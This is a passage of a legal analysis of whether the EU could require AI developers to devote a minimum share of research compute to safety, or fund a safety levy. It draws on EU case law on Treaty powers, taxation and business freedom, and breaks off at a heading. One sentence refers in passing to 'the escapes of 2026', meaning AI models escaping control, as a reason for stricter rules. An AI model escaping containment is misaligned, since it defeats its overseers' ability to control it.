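The leading case concerns a 1998 directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. Germany challenged it, and in *Tobacco Advertising* (2000) the Court of Justice annulled the whole directive. The Court held that Article 114 (then Article 100a) gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law must genuinely aim to improve the internal market, and the Court checks whether it does so in either of two ways:

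- The law may remove obstacles to trade between member states. It may also prevent future obstacles, but they must be likely and the law must be designed to prevent them.
- The law may remove distortions of competition, such as cost advantages that companies owe to lenient national rules. The distortions must be appreciable.

Neither differences between national laws nor an abstract risk that they will cause problems is enough. The Court thought the EU could have banned tobacco advertising in the press, because newspapers cross borders and member states were tightening their rules on such advertising. But banning it on posters, parasols and ashtrays did not help anyone to trade in those products. Advertising agencies in lenient countries did earn more, but the Court considered the effect on competition too remote. The directive also let member states adopt stricter rules and did not guarantee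 that products complying with it could circulate freely.

The EU then adopted a narrower directive that banned tobacco advertising in print and on radio, and tobacco companies' sponsorship of radio programmes (Quimbee, *Germany v. European Parliament and Council (Tobacco advertising II)*). Germany challenged that directive too, but the Court upheld it in 2006.

In its ruling on the first directive, the Court held that public health may be a decisive factor in the legislature's choices, provided that the law meets the internal market conditions. Parliament and the Council could therefore adopt a safety share mainly to make AI safer, but they would still have to show how it improves the market.

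The Court was more lenient in *Vodafone* (2010), which concerned a cap on what phone companies could charge customers for calls abroad. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), the average call had cost €1.15 a minute, more than five times the actual wholesale cost. Solicitors Journal's *Keep on roaming* summarises the companies' objection that national rules were uniformly weak, so the EU had no differences to harmonise. The Court replied that member states were under pressure to act and would probably have capped the prices customers paid but not the prices networks charged each other, which could have seriously distorted competition. The EU could step in before any of them did.

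In 2014 the Court upheld another preventive law, which regulated short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). Several member states had restricted the practice in different ways during the 2008 financial crisis. The law let the EU's securities regulator impose its own restrictions in an emergency, and the United Kingdom challenged that power. *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) quotes the Court's conclusion that harmonisation was meant to prevent new obstacles and "the continuing application of divergent measures by Member States".

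### Would national safety shares diverge?

Governments had already adopted conflicting rules before the short-selling law, and public authorities and consumer groups across the EU had complained persistently about prices before the roaming cap. However, no member state appears to have proposed a minimum share for safety research. The figures in public debate come from researchers and campaigners, and their disagreement does not make it likely that member states will enact different percentages.

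The AI Act also makes conflicting national laws less likely. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. A national law requiring providers of models already on the market to spend a minimum share on safety research would probably conflict with the Act.

A national government might have more freedom over the pre-market research that the Act does not regulate. But few of the most capable models come from laboratories in the EU, and France has little reason to be the first to impose a cost on Mistral that the company's foreign rivals would not bear.

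Supporters of a safety share could answer that they are amending an existing internal market law. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), a case about firearms, the Court of Justice assessed the legal basis of an amendment together with the law it amended, and confirmed that the legislature may adapt harmonised rules to new circumstances and knowledge. Parliament and the Council might therefore not have to prove a new conflict between national laws for every duty they add. They could argue that the AI Act already creates a single market for models and that the escapes of 2026 exposed weaknesses in its safety rules.

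That argument would work well for a stricter duty to contain models during testing. It is weaker for a rule that a minimum share of all research compute go to safety, because the amendment would extend the Act to research that the legislature deliberately left out. The case would be much easier to make if two or three national parliaments were debating different percentages. The Commission could document those debates in its impact assessment, the study that normally accompanies a major proposal.

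### Does internal research concern the market?

Even different national minimums would not necessarily hinder trade. If France required laboratories on its territory to devote 20 percent of their research compute to safety and Germany required 10 percent, a French developer could still sell its model in Germany. A country would create a trade barrier only if it applied its minimum to the developers of all models sold there.

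Unequal competition is a more promising argument. In *Tobacco Advertising* the Court contrasted the advertising agencies' remote advantages with differences in production costs. Such differences had led the EU to harmonise national programmes for reducing waste from factories that make titanium dioxide, a white pigment. That law changed how the factories operated but not the pigment they sold. Article 114 can therefore apply to a company's internal operations if national rules give its competitors an appreciable cost advantage.

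Research compute is a production cost too. If a unit costs €50 million, the hypothetical provider would redirect €600 million a year to meet a French minimum of 20 percent. A German competitor with the same budget and the same 8 units of safety research would redirect only €100 million to meet a minimum of 10 percent. The difference in their real costs would be less than €500 million, because the French company would still get useful research from the redirected compute, but the difference would probably be appreciable.

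However, the inequality in this example is hypothetical. No EU country currently requires a minimum share, so a uniform 20 percent minimum would not remove any difference between developers in France and Germany. It might put both at a disadvantage against developers that sell only outside the EU. Phone companies made a similar argument about uniformly weak national rules in *Vodafone*. They lost only because the Court believed that governments were likely to act.

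### Does a link to market access solve the problem?

The law could allow a provider to place a model with systemic risk on the EU market only if the provider had devoted at least 20 percent of its research compute to safety during the previous year. It could also guarantee that a provider meeting this condition may sell its model in every member state, and forbid national governments from demanding more. That would avoid one of the faults of the 1998 tobacco directive.

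EU law already makes some sales depend on how a company did its research. It bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, although the tests leave no trace in the finished product. A minimum share for safety research would likewise not be invalid merely because a customer could not detect it in the model.

But if a condition of sale were enough by itself to justify using Article 114, the EU could regulate anything a company does, from its office rents to its charitable donations. The Court rejected such a general power in 2000. A guarantee of free movement also achieves little if no member state was going to keep the models out.

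The link to the market is much closer if the duty concerns a fault in the model on sale. National authorities can disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, while both remained available in most of the EU. A common rule could prevent such differences by requiring a provider to have a staffed research plan before it sells a model with a serious unsolved fault. A company-wide spending percentage is less closely linked to the market, because a provider could meet it with research on models it never sells in the EU.

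The Court allows an internal market law to include some rules that do not help trade, if they stop companies from circumventing the rules that do. A duty to record safety compute might qualify, since the records would help the Commission check whether a provider had tried to mitigate a risk. A 20 percent minimum is harder to justify this way, because a provider that deals with all its systemic risks using 2 units is not circumventing any rule.

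A separate law setting a company-wide minimum would therefore probably fail if the Court strictly applied the test it set in *Tobacco Advertising* (2000). An amendment to the AI Act would have a better chance, particularly if governments were already preparing different national rules. The Court has rarely annulled a law on this ground since that judgment, so even a law with a weak legal basis might survive.

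A member state could challenge the law directly within about two months of its publication, as Germany did. Companies usually cannot challenge a general law directly, so Vodafone and three competitors brought their case in an English court, which referred it to the Court of Justice. A provider could also wait for the Commission to fine it and then argue that the law behind the fine was invalid.

### Four other Treaty powers

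Parliament and the Council must choose the Treaty article for a new law on objective factors, including the law's aim and content, as the General Court (2024) confirmed in *Deutsche Bank v SRB*, a dispute over bank contributions. They cannot choose an article just because it has the easiest voting rule.

| Treaty power | Voting rule | Main obstacle to a safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research policy (Articles 179 to 182) | Qualified majority in the Council, with Parliament's approval, for the main programme | It supports and coordinates research but does not clearly allow duties on private companies |
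| Industrial policy (Article 173) | Qualified majority in the Council, with Parliament's approval | It expressly excludes the harmonisation of national laws |
| Emergency economic measures (Article 122) | Qualified majority in the Council; Parliament has no vote | It requires an exceptional economic situation, and research takes a long time |
| Residual power (Article 352) | Unanimity in the Council, with Parliament's consent | One government can veto the law, and the EU must lack the necessary power elsewhere |

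The research articles would let the EU pay for safety research. Its main research programme could fund university laboratories, or offer companies grants and computing time on condition that they use part of these for safety work. Article 182(5) also allows measures to create a European research area, in which researchers and knowledge circulate freely. But Article 179 refers to encouraging companies' research, and telling a company how to divide its own budget would go much further than that.

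Article 173 excludes harmonisation, but the EU can still combine industrial policy with Article 114. It did so in the Chips Act of 2023, which supports semiconductor production and contains rules for supply shortages. A similar AI law could subsidise safety research under Article 173 and impose duties under Article 114, but the duties would still have to pass the internal market test. Under *Tobacco Advertising*, the EU also may not use one article to get around an express ban on harmonisation in another.

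Article 122 can support a compulsory payment. When energy prices soared in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council used it to impose a temporary contribution of at least 33 percent of surplus profits on oil, gas, coal and refining companies. A severe AI-driven cyberattack that interrupted essential supplies might also justify emergency measures, such as temporary limits on certain models. But a permanent minimum share for safety research would be hard to present as a response to such an emergency.

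Article 352 is the most flexible power, since it allows action necessary to achieve one of the EU's objectives when the Treaties provide no other power. It is also the hardest to use, because the Council must act unanimously. German law requires the national parliament to pass a statute before Germany's minister may vote for such a measure, and governments that host AI developers could demand concessions in return for their votes. The Council also cannot use Article 352 to harmonise national laws where the Treaties exclude harmonisation.

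### When a levy becomes a tax

A levy for a common research fund creates another difficulty, because Article 114(2) excludes "fiscal provisions". The Treaty does not define the term. If it covers the levy, the EU would have to use Article 113 for an indirect tax, or Article 115 for other taxes that directly affect the internal market. Under both articles, the Council must act unanimously and only has to consult Parliament. A 2018 proposal for an EU tax on digital services failed because several governments opposed it.

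The closest precedent is the Single Resolution Fund, which pays for the orderly rescue or closure of failing banks so that taxpayers do not have to. Banks in the participating countries had to pay into it between 2016 and 2023 until it equaled at least 1 percent of their customers' guaranteed deposits. Deutsche Bank argued that its contribution was really a tax and so could not be based on Article 114.

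The General Court disagreed. It relied on an older Court of Justice ruling that a levy on one sector is not fiscal if the money goes directly to that sector's costs and those costs are necessary for the sector to function. The fund could spend the banks' money only on dealing with failing banks. Every bank benefited from a more stable financial system, and a failing bank might also benefit from the fund directly. The General Court also noted that the authorities set a target for the whole fund and divided it among the banks, partly according to risk, rather than applying a tax rate to each bank's deposits or profits.

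The General Court called this an insurance-based logic. In *ABLV Bank v SRB*, however, Advocate General Kokott (2022) advised the Court of Justice that the contributions were not like insurance premiums, because paying them gives a bank no right to the fund's help. The comparison is also limited because the banks would still owe the same total if they all became safer while deposits stayed the same.

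An AI levy could copy this method. If a safety research fund needed €1 billion a year and three providers had risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, they would pay €500 million, €300 million and €200 million. If the first provider halved its score to 25, it would pay €333 million, while the others would pay €400 million and €267 million. The fund would still receive €1 billion, and the first provider would have a financial reason to reduce its risks. By contrast, a levy of 2 percent on every provider's revenue would look much more like a tax.

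The use of the money matters at least as much as the formula. A fund that developed tests and safeguards for the contributing companies' own models would resemble the bank fund. It probably would not if the money financed general university research or went into the EU budget. AI companies also may not depend on one another the way banks do. When one bank fails, depositors may withdraw money from others. An accident involving one company's model might lead to restrictions on the whole industry, but most of the benefit of safer AI would go to the public, which makes the payment look more like a tax.

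The banking case is not a perfect precedent for the transfer of money either. The participating governments signed a separate treaty to move the contributions they collected into the common fund, because they thought EU law did not oblige them to do so. *An Overview of the Legal Framework of the Banking Union* (Podgórski, 2018) describes the legal basis of the wider system for dealing with failing banks as disputed.

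A levy that is not a tax can still be unlawful because of how it is calculated. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General Spielmann* (2026), the Advocate General found errors of law in the calculation of the banks' contributions for 2022 and 2023. He found, among other errors, that the board that runs the fund had exceeded an annual cap of 12.5 percent of the target. His opinion does not bind the Court, and the release does not mention the tax question.

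A minimum safety share avoids the fiscal exclusion if the provider keeps the money and compute, since it then pays nothing to a public body. In that respect, a Treaty basis is easier to find for a minimum share than for a levy.

### Could member states do it themselves?

Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU may act outside its exclusive powers only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better. This requirement would probably cause less difficulty than Article 114. A developer can sell the same model in all 27 countries, and harm from the model can cross borders. If one country imposed a high minimum, a company could move its research to another. In *Vodafone* the Court accepted a common EU approach because the retail and wholesale prices of roaming calls depended on each other, and the link between national AI markets is at least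 as close.

Opponents could reply that any government can fund safety research without an EU law. That is a good argument against the claim that only the EU can increase the amount of research. It is less convincing if the aim is to make large developers do the work on their own models, because losing access to the whole EU market is a much stronger threat than losing access to one country's.

National parliaments can object within eight weeks of receiving a draft law. Each country has two votes, and objections worth 18 of the 54 votes normally force the Commission to reconsider its proposal. It may still keep the text if it gives reasons. The Court of Justice appears never to have annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity, so these objections may matter more than a later lawsuit.

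### Research in the United States and China

Most of the affected research would take place outside the EU. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if its offices and computers are elsewhere. This rule determines which companies the Act covers, but not how much of their worldwide research the EU may regulate.

The Court of Justice has accepted laws with considerable effects abroad when they have a real link to the EU. In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), it let the EU charge airlines for emissions from flights to and from EU airports, including emissions over other countries and the open sea. In a 2016 case, it held that the EU's ban on selling cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients could apply even when the tests were done to meet other countries' rules, if the company used the results to prove that its product was safe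 for the EU market.

A safety share would have a similar link if it covered research on a model sold in the EU. The link would be weaker if the percentage applied to all of a company's research, including work on a model for the US armed forces or on products sold only in China. Drafters could count only research for models on the EU market, but this would make the minimum easier to meet. If 40 of the invented provider's 100 units went to those models, including all 8 of its safety units, its share would already be 20 percent and it would not have to move any compute. Under a worldwide calculation, it would have to move 12 units.

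Enforcement would also be harder abroad. The Commission cannot inspect a data centre in Texas without American consent, so it would depend heavily on the company's logs and outside auditors. Foreign governments may resist. After the airline judgment, the United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines to comply, and the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

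A provider that earns a lot from European customers would probably hesitate to leave the market. The EU has less influence over a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights for free. Free distribution can still count as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, so the duty could apply. But if the company has no staff or assets in the EU, the Commission may be unable to collect a fine.

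## The freedom to conduct a business and how strictly courts protect it

Even a law with a secure Treaty basis must respect the Charter. A safety share clearly interferes with the freedom to conduct a business because it dictates how a company uses part of its research compute. But this is one of the Charter's weaker rights, and EU courts normally let Parliament and the Council restrict it unless the restriction is manifestly inappropriate, meaning plainly unsuited to its aim. In November 2025, Amazon lost a case under that standard over duties that resemble the AI Act's systemic-risk rules.

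### A company's right to use its own resources

Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws ...". It covers the freedom to carry on an economic activity, freedom of contract and free competition. The Court of Justice has interpreted it to also cover a business's budgets and machines, which the text doesn't mention.

In *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), two film companies wanted UPC, an Austrian internet provider, to block a website that offered their films without permission. An Austrian appeal court ordered the block but let UPC choose the method. UPC objected that users could get around any block and that some methods were far too expensive. The Court of Justice held that Article 16 includes a company's right to use its economic, technical and financial resources freely, within the limits of its liability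 for its own acts. A measure interferes with that right if it obliges the company to take steps that may cost a lot, considerably affect how it organises its work, or require difficult technical solutions.

A safety share easily meets this test. To reach a 20 percent minimum, the invented provider would have to move 12 of its 100 units of research compute, worth €600 million a year in the earlier example, to safety and reorganise its research around the change. Even a company that already devoted 25 percent to safety would lose the freedom to go below 20. The interference is still lawful if it meets the Charter's conditions for restricting rights.

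### The four conditions for a restriction

Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions for restricting this freedom. First, the law must provide for the restriction and define its scope, so that companies can foresee what they have to do. An EU regulation normally meets this condition, but one that set a percentage and let officials decide case by case what counts as safety research would be easier to challenge.

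The restriction must also respect the essence of the right, so it may limit a company's freedom but not remove its substance. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2014), the order against UPC left the essence intact partly because the company could choose the measures that best suited its resources. UPC could also avoid penalties by proving that it had taken all reasonable measures, so it would not have to make "unbearable sacrifices". The Court considered sparing UPC such sacrifices especially fair because the company had not infringed copyright itself.

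The Advocate General in the case, unlike the Court, thought that only an order naming specific measures could balance the parties' rights fairly (*UPC Telekabel Wien, Case C-314/12, Court of Justice of the European Union*, JIPLP, 2014). A company that has to achieve a result by unspecified means must guess how much effort is enough. A fixed percentage would spare AI developers that uncertainty, but it would take away the flexibility that the Court valued.

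The third condition is that the restriction must serve an aim of general interest recognised by the EU or protect other people's rights. Companies rarely win on this point. The AI Act's aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights would almost certainly qualify.

Finally, the restriction must be proportionate. Courts decide most cases on this condition, and the result depends heavily on how closely they examine the legislature's choice.

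### Free football clips and a broad power to intervene

The Court of Justice explained why that examination is usually light in *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky had bought the exclusive right to show Europa League football matches in Austria and agreed to let the public broadcaster ORF make short news reports about them for €700 a minute. But an EU directive gave other broadcasters a right to use short extracts for news and capped the price at the extra cost of providing access. Sky had no extra cost, so it could no longer charge ORF for the extracts.

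The German and Austrian constitutional courts had both considered free access of this kind disproportionate under their constitutions. The Court of Justice nevertheless upheld the directive, holding that the legislature could give the public's access to information priority over Sky's freedom of contract.

In *Sky Österreich*, the Court started from the wording of Article 16, which ties the freedom to conduct a business to existing laws. Most other freedoms in the same part of the Charter have no such link, though some of the social rights in the part on solidarity do. The Court concluded that public authorities may limit business freedom through "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest, and that this affects how judges apply the proportionality test.

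*Sky Österreich* helps supporters of a safety share because the directive overrode a commercial decision about an asset on which Sky spent several million euros a year. But the directive affected only short news extracts, and Sky could still sell the matches exclusively. A safety share would affect a developer's whole research programme.

### How Amazon challenged its systemic-risk duties

The closest precedent concerns the DSA, the law behind the platform fees that TikTok and Meta challenged. The DSA places its strictest duties on "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Amazon published figures in February 2023 showing that its store had more than that, and the Commission designated it as a very large platform in April. Amazon argued that the DSA was invalid because it imposed these duties on online marketplaces,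 but did not dispute its user count.

A designated platform must assess the systemic risks of its service and, where necessary, change the service to reduce them. It must pay for an independent audit, run a compliance department, give researchers access to data and pay the Commission's supervisory fee. It must also publish a searchable archive of its advertisements and offer users at least one version of its recommendations that does not rely on personal profiles.

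In *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), the General Court readily found an interference with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business. It applied the test from *UPC Telekabel* and held that the duties could be costly, affect Amazon's organisation considerably or require complex technical solutions. Amazon accepted that the law provided for the duties and that they left the essence of its freedom intact. The court agreed that the essence was intact because Amazon could still run a marketplace.

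On the remaining issue, proportionality, the General Court held that the legislature has broad discretion when it makes political, economic and social choices and has to carry out complex assessments. In such cases, a court may find a measure unlawful only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The General Court added that consumer protection can justify even substantial financial losses for some companies.

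Amazon first argued that marketplaces cause no systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system in which one failure can spread. The General Court replied that the DSA concerns risks to society as a whole, which can arise from a single platform if it reaches enough people. The court also noted that Amazon's own rules banned deceptive and political advertisements, among others, which suggested that such content could appear in the store. An AI developer that publishes warnings about its own models would have similar difficulty arguing that they pose no systemic risks.

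Global Freedom of Expression's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* describes this judgment as the first to clarify what "systemic risk" means in the DSA. The judgment's exact reach is disputed. The DSA Observatory, a research project, relied on it to criticise a working paper by the legal scholar Catalin Stanescu, who responded in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (2026). The AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, so a court could not simply apply the DSA's definition to it.

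Amazon also proposed milder rules that the legislature could have adopted.

| Amazon's alternative | Why the General Court rejected it |
| --- | --- |
| Exclude marketplaces from the strictest duties | Marketplaces can also cause systemic risks, so the law would reduce those risks less effectively |
| Designate platforms by qualitative criteria, or let them rebut a presumption | Case-by-case assessment would take longer and use up the Commission's resources |
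| Show the advertisement archive only to researchers and authorities | Consumers, journalists and consumer groups would lose a way to detect harmful advertising |

The General Court did not strictly need these answers, because it had already held that the existence of a less restrictive option cannot by itself prove a violation of Article 16. That holding is hard to reconcile with the court's own proportionality test, under which a measure may not go beyond what is necessary. In practice, a company that challenges an EU law of this kind has to show that the legislature's choice was plainly wrong. Pointing to a sensible alternative helps but is not enough.

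Amazon also failed in its challenge to the Commission's impact assessment, which it said relied on unreliable economic assumptions and left out some costs. The judges held that the legislature does not need an impact assessment in every case and is not bound by one. Even if the Commission had underestimated the costs, that alone would not make the law manifestly disproportionate.

Amazon's evidence of the costs was weak. It complained of complex changes to its computer systems but gave no estimate of their cost. Its economic study cited research from 1953 as evidence that the archive would help competitors copy successful advertisements, but did not make clear that the findings applied to online platforms. A developer that documented a loss of €600 million a year would have a much stronger case, although under this judgment a measure can be lawful even if it imposes a large cost.

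The General Court dismissed the whole action. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), a press release on the case, the duties also restricted Amazon's freedom of expression and the confidentiality of its business information, but the judges considered both restrictions justified.

### The appeals are still pending

Amazon has appealed to the Court of Justice (Tar, February 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). The Commission has also appealed, although it won. Peers listed both appeals in October 2026 and recorded no ruling in either.

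The Commission's appeal is about procedure. A company that challenges a decision addressed to it may also argue that the law behind the decision is invalid, but only if the two have a direct legal connection. The Commission argues that Amazon's designation lacked such a connection to the duties Amazon was actually challenging, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). The General Court disagreed because the designation applied the 45 million threshold, which triggers the duties.

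If the Court of Justice accepts the Commission's argument, it may not need to rule on Article 16. Companies might then have to wait for the Commission to enforce a particular duty before they could contest it. For an AI developer, that could mean spending less than the required share on safety research and challenging the law only after being fined.

Two other companies have failed in similar cases. eucrim's *GC* reports that the General Court rejected a challenge by Zalando, a German fashion retailer, in September 2025, and Zalando has appealed. In October 2026 the court rejected a challenge by the company behind the pornography site Stripchat, whose arguments included legal certainty and equal treatment, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). The company had continued its case after the Commission withdrew the designation.

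### Cases in which business freedom prevailed

Companies have had more success against national courts and governments. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for musicians and authors, wanted an internet provider to stop its customers from sharing music illegally. The provider would have had to filter all its customers' communications, permanently and at its own expense. The Court of Justice considered this a serious infringement of the provider's freedom to conduct its business, because the provider would need a complicated and costly computer system.

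That finding was one of several reasons for the ruling. EU law already prohibited a general duty to monitor internet traffic and required copyright remedies not to be unnecessarily complicated or costly. The filter also threatened customers' privacy and their freedom to receive information. A safety share would raise fewer such problems, because shifting compute between research projects does not normally affect the rights of a company's customers.

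*Alemo-Herron* (2013) gives companies a stronger argument. A London council had transferred its leisure services to a private company, whose business Parkwood later took over. The workers' contracts tied their pay to agreements negotiated by a public-sector body in which Parkwood could not take part. When that body agreed pay rises after the transfer, Parkwood refused to pay them. The Court of Justice held that binding Parkwood to future agreements it could not influence would reduce its freedom of contract so severely that it could affect the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business.

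A developer could compare itself with Parkwood if officials raised the required percentage every year without consulting it. But a fixed percentage or a published timetable for increases would be much more predictable. The Court also narrowed the principle in *Asklepios* (2017), where it accepted that a similar clause can bind a new employer if national law lets that employer adapt the terms, by agreement or on its own.

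*AGET Iraklis* (2016) more directly concerned a company's control over its own resources. A Greek cement maker wanted to close a plant, but the government refused to authorise the layoffs. The Court of Justice accepted that, in principle, a state may protect workers by requiring permission for mass redundancies. It rejected the Greek system partly because the criteria officials had to consider, the company's situation and the state of the labour market, were too imprecise for employers to tell in advance when permission would be refused. A duty to spend "enough" on safety, with no guidance on what was enough, could have a similar weakness.

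In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), Telekom Deutschland had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank that was subject to US sanctions, and an EU law restricted European companies from complying with those sanctions. The Court held that a national judge could undo the termination, but had to consider whether this would cause Telekom Deutschland disproportionate losses. The ruling suggests that a minimum safety share would be easier to defend if it exempted companies facing real hardship.

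In none of these cases did the Court of Justice annul an EU law for violating Article 16, and it appears never to have done so on the basis of that article alone. *Scarlet Extended* concerned an order that a national court might impose, *Alemo-Herron* concerned the interpretation of a directive, and *AGET Iraklis* concerned a national law that also restricted the freedom to establish a business in another member state. The broad discretion that protected the DSA belongs to the EU legislature.

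### Does control over research go deeper than compliance costs?

A developer's best response to *Amazon* is that a safety share is a different kind of burden. Amazon could reduce the cost of its duties by finding a cheaper auditor or writing better software, but a company that must devote 20 percent of its research compute to safety cannot reduce that share by working more efficiently.

The order in *UPC Telekabel* also specified a result and let the company decide how much to spend on it, whereas a safety share would fix the spending and not the result. The company could defend itself by showing that it had taken every reasonable measure, which helped to justify the order. A safety share offers no such defence, so a provider that had taken every reasonable measure against its models' risks with 2 units would still have to spend another 18.

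Research also determines what a developer can sell in a year or two. If a law makes the hypothetical provider cut capability research from 92 units to 80, its next model may arrive later or perform worse than a rival's. In this respect, a safety share interferes with the business more than an audit does.

But the DSA also affects decisions at the centre of a business. One of its recitals describes the ranking of information as "a core part" of a platform's business, and the General Court still accepted the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. However, that duty let Amazon keep its profiled recommendations as the default. The provider would have no such choice over its 12 units, though it would choose the safety projects, own the results and perhaps profit from them.

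The source of the risk also matters. In *UPC Telekabel*, the Court was reluctant to demand great sacrifices from a company that had merely connected its customers to someone else's illegal website. AI developers, by contrast, build the models whose risks the law is meant to reduce, so making them bear the cost is fairer. This argument is weaker when a company must fund research into risks that its own models do not pose.

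A safety share therefore seems to intrude more deeply on the freedom to conduct a business than ordinary compliance costs do. At 20 percent, it still seems to leave the essence of that freedom intact, because the provider could develop and sell models with the other four fifths of its research compute. At 90 percent, a court might well conclude that the provider no longer ran its own research.

### Would a court apply a stricter standard?

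A developer could ask for closer scrutiny by relying on *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the Court of Justice struck down a directive on storing people's phone and internet records. The Court held that the legislature can have less discretion when a law interferes with fundamental rights, depending on the field, the right affected, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference. It reviewed the directive strictly because the directive affected the privacy of almost everyone in Europe.

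Most of those factors favour the legislature here. Article 16 allows broad intervention, and preventing serious accidents or attacks is at least as important as the consumer protection that outweighed Amazon's costs. Judges are also poorly placed to decide how much safety research is enough when AI researchers disagree about it. The developer's best argument is that the interference is serious, and that argument becomes stronger as the required percentage rises.

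EU courts would most likely keep the "manifestly inappropriate" standard but look harder at the evidence for a high percentage. Under that standard, they can still annul a measure for lack of evidence. In *Lithuania and Others v Parliament and Council* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled a rule requiring lorries used in international transport to return to their company's base every eight weeks, because Parliament and the Council could not show that they had had enough information to assess whether the rule was proportionate. The General Court cited the same judgment against Amazon to support the point that the legislature can sometimes do without an impact assessment, though it still needs some factual basis for its choice.

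The Commission would benefit less from the lenient standard if it ordered a single provider to do research, because Article 93 of the AI Act allows only necessary and appropriate measures.

### Property, equal treatment and scientific research

A developer could also rely on the right to property in Article 17 of the Charter, but would probably gain little. In *Amazon*, the General Court held that administrative burdens do not interfere with property, and that any interference would be justified for the same reasons as the restriction of business freedom. A safety share goes further, because it restricts what a company may do with chips it owns. But the company keeps the chips, and Article 17 allows the law to regulate the use of property where the general interest requires it.

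Rented compute might receive even less protection. In *Sky Österreich*, the Court of Justice held that the broadcaster had no protected right to charge more than its extra costs, because it signed its contract after the directive entered into force. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *events of high interest exclusive broadcasting rights and freedom of information* (2013) called this "a kind of logical inversion", since the Court used the disputed restriction to show that there was no property right to restrict. If courts still follow *Sky Österreich*, a developer that rents chips after a minimum safety share becomes law could not claim a protected right to use all of them for capability research. Claims based on earlier contracts would be harder to dismiss, which is a reason for a transitional period.

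The principle of equal treatment in Article 20 requires the EU to treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless it has an objective reason not to. A provider with a fairly harmless model might complain that it must spend the same 20 percent as the developer of a dangerous one. Amazon made a similar complaint about having the same duties as social networks, and lost because marketplaces can cause many of the same risks. The General Court also accepted that a simple threshold can be better than slow individual assessment.

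Larger developers might object that smaller competitors escape the duty. Amazon argued that illegal products were more common on small marketplaces, but the General Court accepted the threshold of 45 million users because a large platform can expose more people to such products. The court added that even if Amazon's checks had been effective so far, future risks remained possible. But the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations measures training compute rather than the number of people a model can harm. Supporters of a safety share would need to explain why compute is still a reasonable way to decide which companies should do more safety research.

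A developer might also make a less familiar argument under Article 13, that the EU would be steering science if it forced researchers to leave one subject for another. Article 13 provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and, unlike Article 16, is not weakened by a reference to existing laws. According to the official explanations to the Charter, this freedom derives mainly from freedom of thought and expression, which courts often protect more strictly than business interests.

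In the best-known case on Article 13, *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court of Justice ruled against Hungarian restrictions on foreign universities, which had pushed the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna. The Court does not appear to have decided whether a company can use Article 13 to defend its research budget. Even if it can, a safety share would not ban any subject or stop anyone from publishing, and Article 52(1) allows proportionate limits on this freedom too. The developer's argument would be stronger if officials had to approve each safety project, because they could then reject research whose methods or conclusions they disliked.

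## How other EU laws make companies invest

EU law already makes some companies pay for work they might not have chosen to do. Its rules on carbon storage, films, wastewater and medicines for children are close enough to a safety share to serve as precedents, though none of them sets how much of its research budget a company must spend on one subject. The carbon storage duty matters most because oil and gas producers are fighting it in court with many of the arguments an AI developer would use.

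### Fifty million tonnes, divided by past output

The Net-Zero Industry Act, a 2024 regulation that promotes clean technology, sets a target for storing carbon dioxide captured from factories such as cement works and chemical plants. By 2030, underground sites in the EU must be able to take in at least 50 million tonnes a year. Article 23 requires oil and gas producers to contribute to this capacity.

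*Article 23 on Trial* (2026), a legal brief from Bellona, an environmental group that supports the duty, uses the Act's recitals to explain the deadlock that Parliament and the Council wanted to end. Factories hesitate to capture carbon dioxide without somewhere to store it, and storage companies hesitate to build sites without customers. Parliament and the Council chose oil and gas producers to move first because they have the geological data, the drilling skills and often the depleted fields.

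Each producer's part of the target depends on its share of EU oil and gas production from 2020 to 2023. In May 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation with the detailed rules, including an exemption for small producers. That month it also adopted a decision that sets individual amounts for 44 named companies. These companies operate in 11 member states, according to *Net-Zero Industry Act (NZIA)*, a summary by the Norwegian law firm Thommessen.

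A company with 10 percent of the counted output must provide 5 million tonnes of yearly capacity. As with a safety share, the amount depends on the total used to calculate it. The Commission left exempt producers out of that total, which increased everyone else's part. If exempt producers had accounted for a tenth of all output, a company with 9 percent of all output would have to provide 5 million tonnes instead of 4.5 million.

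A producer may develop a site alone, join with others or pay another company to provide the capacity, anywhere in the EU. National governments had until June 2026 to introduce penalties for producers that fail to contribute.

This is the closest EU law comes to a general order to invest, but it sets a required capacity rather than a required amount of spending. A producer that finds a cheap site keeps the savings, whereas an AI developer that found a cheaper way to do safety research would still have to spend the full share.

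A safety law could copy this method by setting an industry-wide total. Suppose it required 60 units of safety compute a year, and three providers had used 100, 150 and 50 units of research compute in the reference period. They would owe 20, 30 and 10 units, or 20 percent of each provider's research compute. If the first provider then doubled its research compute to 200 units, it would still owe 20 units, which would be only 10 percent. A four-year reference period makes sense for oil output, which changes slowly, but AI compute changes too quickly for it. The obligation would also still be measured in compute, because regulators have no measure of safety research comparable to a tonne of storage.

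### Does a site have to work by 2030?

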